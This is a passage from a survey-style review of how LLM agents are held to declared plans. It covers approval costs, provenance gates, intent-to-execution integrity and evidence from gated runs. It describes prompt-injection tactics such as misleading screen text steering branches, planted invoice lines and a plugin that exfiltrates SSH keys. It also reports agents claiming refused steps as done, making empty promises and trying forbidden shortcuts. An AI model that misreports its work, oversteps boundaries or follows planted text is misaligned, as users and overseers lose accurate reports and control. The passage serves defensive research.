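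They tested four designs on AgentDojo. The simplest, a ReAct agent, asks for approval before every consequential action. The next tracks which information comes from untrusted sources and asks only if a call breaks the security policy. FIDES, an existing system, also hides untrusted text from the planning model unless the model requests it. Once the model has read such text, its consequential actions need approval.

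Prudentia, their own system, adds knowledge of the policies to FIDES, so the model can look for a way to do the task that needs no approval. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text before reading it. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, endorsing the email once lets the agent carry out all ten, where it might otherwise need ten separate approvals. The table shows the results with o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025.

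| Design | Approvals across the benchmark | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when a call breaks the policy | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

The second design finished as many tasks as the first with a third fewer approvals. With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and completed 73.2% of tasks, while FIDES needed 36.8 and completed 75.7%. On a separate set of web tasks, Prudentia needed no approvals, while the simplest agent needed between 1 and 3.65 per task. Those tasks only asked the agent to comment on a post or upvote one, which was easy to do without reading untrusted text.

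The study had no human participants. The software treated every call in a successful run as approved by a person and left failed runs out of the approval load. In most failed runs the agent kept attempting calls that broke the policy, so a real user would have seen more requests than were counted, at least until they stopped the agent.

The number of approvals is also a poor measure of the effort each one takes. Checking a 380-euro payment takes a moment, while endorsing an email with ten jobs means reading all ten and thinking about what the agent might do with each. If the reader misses a planted eleventh job, the agent can carry it out without asking again. Kolluri and colleagues share Tallam and Miller's concern about careless approval, but the number of requests is only part of that problem.

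When the model considers reading untrusted text, Prudentia also requires it to declare why and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. This is meant to make the model look for a way to avoid reading the text. The list is another advisory plan, because the security checks use the labels on the data instead.

Binding an agent to an approved plan could reduce approvals in a different way, because the agent would ask once for the whole plan and again only to depart from it. For the invoice, it would make one request instead of separate requests for the payment and the email, and a second if the bill turned out to be on the portal. None of these experiments measured whether people would find that easier, or whether they would check a plan as carefully as they check a payment.

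### The costs and the evidence for them

| Cost | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Piet and colleagues found no WebArena task that needs replanning. Li and colleagues found 6 among AgentDojo's 97 and wrote 60 more, on which systems with fixed plans did badly. Kaer, which replans from limited information, completed fewer tasks than a system that replans freely. | How often real users' tasks need replanning |
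| Wrongly blocked actions | One of the airline gates was wrong in 40 of 42 blocks. CaMeL and CaMeLoT both blocked 17 of 97 legitimate tasks. | How often a gate that enforces a plan, not a policy, would be wrong |
| Time | Baya took 327 seconds per task, against 87 for a ReAct agent with the same functions. Its earlier version took 82. | How much time users save by reusing programs |
| Interface building | Chow and colleagues built interfaces by hand for four sites. Postmill's own functions support only 33% of its tasks. | How many hours this takes, and how often a site's changes break the interface |
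| Human approvals | Kolluri and colleagues cut approvals on AgentDojo from 48 to about 17 with o3-mini. | How long people take over each approval, and how many mistakes they catch |

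## What a bound plan guarantees about the agent

If every tool call must pass through the enforcing software, binding an agent to its plan guarantees that the tools it runs, and the order it runs them in, are ones the plan allows. This is true whatever the model was trying to do and whatever it has read, because a run with no calls breaks no plan and the software allows a new call only if it keeps the run within the plan.

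The guarantee fails if a call can reach the tools by another route, or if the software is wrong about what has already happened. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) measured the damage from a wrong record in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* In their test, a user gives an agent a project plan, asks for the steps out of order, cancels one midway and sometimes mentions finished ones again. The agent must carry out each available step exactly once, and an episode succeeds only if all 44 turns are free of mistakes. With a gate that refused finished, cancelled and premature steps, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 98% of episodes. When the researchers added errors to the gate's record, success fell to 72% with about 0.8 errors per episode, 41% with 1.9 and 6% with 6.5.

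Binding an agent to its plan guarantees two of the five levels of say-do consistency, tools and order. It guarantees consistent arguments only as far as the plan limits them, and it doesn't guarantee consistent effects or purpose. A run can therefore follow the plan and still depart from what the user had in mind when approving it.

### A permitted value is wrong

Suppose Brook Plumbing has sent the user two March invoices, the user's own for 380 euros and, by mistake, a neighbour's for 290. The plan allows one transfer of up to 400 euros to the account on a March invoice from Brook Plumbing. If the agent pays the neighbour's invoice, the tool, the order of steps and the amount all conform to the plan, but the user's bill is still unpaid.

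Piet and colleagues distinguish outcome manipulation from control-flow hijacking. In outcome manipulation, the attacker changes how the user's task turns out without changing the task itself. In control-flow hijacking, the attacker gets the agent to take actions the attacker has chosen. If a user asks for a watch from a well-known brand, a hijacked agent might wire money to the attacker, while a manipulated agent might buy a copy from a less reputable brand. Piet and colleagues compare hijacking to running an attacker's code, and manipulation to altering a value in the user's own program.

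A fixed plan prevents hijacking and limits manipulation to the actions in the plan. That limit offers little protection when the attacker's goal is one of those actions. If the plan is to approve a code change whenever a model judges it valid, the attacker only has to mislead that model.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in agents that operate a computer through its screen. In the paper's system, which adapts CaMeL, the quarantined model reads the screen and answers questions such as whether a login page is open. The interpreter uses the answers to choose among branches that the planner wrote in advance. Text on the screen could not add an action, but misleading content could cause a wrong answer and send the run down a branch meant for a different situation. The researchers tried two extra checks, one against the page's underlying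 code and one by an independent model. Attacks got past both, and settings that covered more kinds of attack also raised more false alarms on harmless tasks.

The branches also make such an agent useful, because each one prepares it for another situation. But each one adds permitted runs that an attacker can steer towards. The agent's programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. Even with so many branches, of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the restriction, the fixed-plan version completed only 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five.

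Provenance checks, like those CaMeL's interpreter makes, are the usual remedy for wrong values. Foerster and colleagues left them out because a rule about payments cannot be applied to a click that isn't labelled as a payment. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes the check stricter. Its gate admits a call only if the source of each protected argument, the exact effect and the decision to make the call are all authorised against the same record of the action. In 400 coding episodes, no unauthorised value, effect or call got through, and the agent completed 231 tasks safely.

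Neither kind of check can distinguish the neighbour's invoice from the user's own, because both come from the same sender by the same route. Only someone who knows which bill the user owes can add an identifying detail, such as an invoice number, to the plan.

### An action's name hides its effect

The guarantee covers the names of actions, so it is only as informative as those names. If a plan permits a click at certain coordinates, the agent may click whatever is there. The proposed remedy is to use functions with fixed meanings, like the ones Chow and colleagues built for Baya.

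Piet and colleagues point out that a named function can hide choices too. If a shop's `checkout` function picks the shipping and payment method itself, a plan that includes `checkout` doesn't specify either. Having a language model write these functions from live web pages also exposes the model to text planted in the pages, which could corrupt a function that every later plan relies on. People can audit the functions, but Piet and colleagues consider auditing them across many changing sites an unsolved problem.

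Third-party tools raise the same difficulty. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an image-generation add-on that also reads the user's SSH key, a login credential, and sends it to a remote server. A plan to generate an image permits the call to the add-on, so the run conforms to the plan. A sandbox can limit which files and servers the add-on reaches, but it can't prevent misuse of the access the add-on needs for its advertised job.

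Software can also check whether a tool's output matches its description. The monitor in SOTERIA, the system by He and colleagues, does this after every call and aborts the run on a mismatch, because SOTERIA's proofs about plans assume that tools behave as described. However, the check happens after the tool has acted and covers only what the tool reports. If a payment tool sends money to the wrong account and returns a normal confirmation, the monitor does not detect the error.

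### A promised step never happens

A gate cannot make the agent act, and most of the errors that remained with the gate in place in the project test were omissions. Zhang and colleagues traced 68 of them. In 35, the gate wrongly treated an available step as blocked, in 17 the model declined to act although it was told to, and in 16 it made the request with a wrong code or order number. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which enforcement stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

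Checking a plan for required steps before it runs, as CaMeLoT does, helps only if something then carries out the plan. SOTERIA therefore also checks for outstanding steps when the agent finishes. One rule requires an agent that has written a file to read it back. Replanning may also drop a required step. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) proposes keeping such requirements in contracts that the agent cannot edit. If one upload tool fails and the agent switches to another, the contract still requires a scan of the file before any upload. This works for steps that must come before something else, but nothing depends on the message to Dana, so the agent can skip it without any later call being refused.

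Another option is to have a model look for what is missing. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, examined coding runs in which the finished program worked. According to the model that annotated the failures, 56.92% of GLM-5.3's runs left out a necessary safety step, while 30.00% contained a forbidden action. In one run by another model, the agent added a "remember me" option to a login page but never made the server reject expired sessions. In a set of test cases, the best of 14 existing models found only 48.97% of the missing steps, and a model the researchers trained for the task found 57.52%. Nobody had listed these steps beforehand. Finding a declared step that never ran is much easier, because software can compare the declared steps with the steps that ran, as Microsoft's closing report does.

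### Promises the agent cannot keep

Some promised steps are impossible from the start. Suppose the invoice agent ends with "I'll tell Dana as soon as the bank confirms." If the agent runs only when the user writes to it, it can't act when the bank confirms, so Dana won't be told. A gate won't catch this, because the promise is made in a message, without a tool call.

Tang, Shen and colleagues (*Empty Commitments*, 2026) define an empty commitment as a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or surrounding software can carry out. Whether a promise is empty depends on how the agent is set up, so a checker can identify an empty one from a single reply without waiting to see what happens. They sent 293 requests, such as reminders and callbacks, to four small open-weight models. When the models had no tools and no description of their own limits, 45.9% of replies failed. Most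 of these failures were empty commitments, and the rest claimed that something was already done, such as "Reminder set". The checker sometimes flagged honest replies, but the failure rate is still at least 31.5% if every disputed case is counted in the models' favour. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4% of replies, although it also served as the judge.

Giving the small models a scheduling tool cut failures to 14.8%. When they promised a reminder that needed a tool call, they still failed to make the call 7.6% of the time. Tang and colleagues then tried three fixes. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

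| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Refusals of feasible requests, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model what it can and cannot do later | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instruct it to call the right tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite failures | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

The rewriting fix did best overall. Unlike a gate, it leaves the agent's actions alone and changes the promise to match them, so the user gets an accurate statement but still no reminder.

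A gate can keep an agent's actions in line with its plan and still cause the agent to make false statements about them. In the project test, the model learned of a refusal only on the next turn. With a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, 70 of 86 refused steps appeared to the user as completed work. When the user got a notice in the same turn, none of 89 refused steps did.

### The declaration covers almost anything

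A plan that permits very many runs is easy to keep. The agents in EPISTEME, for example, could truthfully label any lasting edit `change-state`. Trimming the agent's permissions to what the plan needs doesn't solve this if the plan needs too much. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) argues that the choice of plan comes first. The invoice agent could search for Brook Plumbing's messages, or read the whole inbox and pick out the invoice. The second plan may need every permission it has, although the first does the job with far less access.

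The proposed remedy is to compare the access needed by several plans that would each do the task well enough. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes showing the planner how much authority each tool carries, because agents often choose a powerful tool where a weaker one would do. Someone still has to decide what counts as doing the task well enough, and users' requests often don't settle that. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) note that "fix this bug" leaves open how much the agent may change. As of April 2026, they found that none of 21 products used a model to check actions against the user's request, although the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode comes close. In 16 of the products, users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and these tend to widen as people click "always allow".

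The enforced rules can also be broader than the sentence a person approved. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a model that turned written policies into code in one attempt. The model got 62.5% of the policies meant to forbid something wrong, typically by leaving out the rule that forbids it. It also dropped the ownership condition from 60% of the policies that depended on one, so a permission for "the assigned nurse" could become one for every nurse. The code was valid in form, so a syntax check would not have caught these errors. A user who approves a plan in plain language needs some assurance that the software enforces the same plan.

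### Intent-to-execution integrity

Qu and colleagues propose a definition of security that covers the whole path from the user's request to its effects. They compare an agent to a compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions. Just as a correct compiler preserves the meaning of the program, a secure agent should preserve the user's intent. They call this requirement intent-to-execution integrity and divide it into four properties.

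| Property | Requirement | Violation in the invoice task | What current methods offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Every action traces back to an instruction from the user | The agent obeys a planted line and forwards the invoices | Fixed plans enforce it, but struggle with tasks that depend on outside information |
| Data flow integrity | Values go only where their origin allows | The message to Dana contains a password from another email | Provenance tracking enforces it, but someone has to write rules for each tool |
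| Judgment integrity | Irrelevant planted text does not change the agent's decisions | The words "checked by head office" lead the agent to choose the wrong invoice | No guarantee |
| Tool integrity | Each tool does only what it advertises | The payment tool also copies the bank login | Sandboxing and code inspection limit the damage |

They argue that the four properties are enough together because an agent only ever reasons, constructs a call or executes one, and the properties protect all three activities. They assessed 11 defences by examining their designs, without running them, and found that none covers all four properties. CaMeL fully enforces the first two and does nothing for the other two.

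Judgment integrity is the most novel of the four, and it has a formal statement. Let q be the user's request, d the outside material, and J(q, d) the agent's decision. If δ is planted content that does not change the right answer, then

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where d ⊕ δ is the material with the planted content added. The equation requires the decision to be stable, but it doesn't have to be correct. An agent that approves every invoice satisfies it. Qu and colleagues accept that the property is hard to formalise, but argue that leaving it out would hide a real gap. To the objection that the whole definition is too strong, they reply that it is an ideal to measure systems against, as formal correctness is for ordinary software.

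The definition also leaves out failures that matter for say-do consistency. It covers only misbehaviour caused by attacks, so an agent that mistakes the neighbour's invoice for the user's without any attacker does not violate it. None of the four properties requires the agent to finish anything, so an agent that did nothing would satisfy them all. The definition describes well what security adds to a bound plan, but a user who wants promises kept also needs the agent to finish the task.

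### Enforced consistency and a consistent agent

A bound run that follows its plan is poor evidence that the model is inclined to follow plans. Zhang and colleagues show this by running the same model on the same project and varying how strongly the software held it to its plan. The table gives the results for Qwen3-235B with ten-step plans.

| What the model received | Episodes without a mistake |
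|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% |
| An accurate checklist at every turn | 55% |
| An instruction at every turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
| The instruction, plus a gate that refuses wrong steps | 98% |

They also tested a program with no memory that tried to carry out every request, and it succeeded every time behind a gate with a perfect record. A gated agent's score therefore measures whether the gate's record is right, and it can't be used to tell a careful agent from one that ignores the plan. Evidence about the model's tendencies has to come from cases where it could have acted differently, such as Oota and colleagues' runs with advisory plans or the poker players' tagged decisions.

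A log of refused calls recovers some of that evidence. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave coding agents small projects containing temptations, such as a forbidden shortcut, and put a gate in front of the service they were using. The boundaries were rules, not steps in a declared plan, but a log of refused calls works the same way for both. In 5 of 90 gated runs, an agent tried to cross a boundary. It was OpenCode with a DeepSeek model each time, and the gate refused all 11 forbidden requests. Judged only by the final state of the service, all three agents tested would have looked equally obedient.

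Such counts don't directly measure how often the agent would misbehave without the gate. When Dhuri ran the agents without one, Codex CLI, which had a clean log behind the gate, crossed a boundary in two runs. Those runs were few and used a different instruction file, so they don't establish a difference, but they show that a clean log behind the gate is weak evidence of how an agent would behave without it. A refusal also changes what the agent does next, so a bound run isn't just an unbound run with the bad calls removed. In *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), a defence blocked 13 unauthorised actions, and in 12 of those runs the agent then completed the authorised action instead. The defence also wrongly blocked nine legitimate actions, and the agent never completed any of them.

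The number of attempted restricted actions also depends on the agent's task and how carefully the harness records attempts. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 attempted a restricted action in 23 of 53 cases, and that the gate stopped all of them. Many of these attempts may have been the agent following instructions, since it was working from documentation that described such actions. An earlier version of the study reported 4 of 54, but its harness counted runs that were cut off too early as runs without an attempt.

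For anything the gate checks, users have no reason to care whether the model would have done the right thing unsupervised. A user whose bank refuses transfers over 400 euros is safe from larger ones whatever the agent is like. But the plan leaves a good deal open, including which invoice the agent pays, what it writes to Dana and whether it writes at all, and those outcomes depend on the model's own tendencies.

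Those tendencies also matter when someone decides to loosen the controls. A month of conforming runs is weak evidence that an operator can safely remove the gate, because the gate produced that record. In the project test, going back to the conversation alone would have cut the same model's success from 98% to 38%. Comparing runs with and without the gate in a test environment gives better evidence. On simulated airline tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that a gate raised Qwen3-235B's success from 39% to 54% but made no difference for Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely tried to break the airline's rules.
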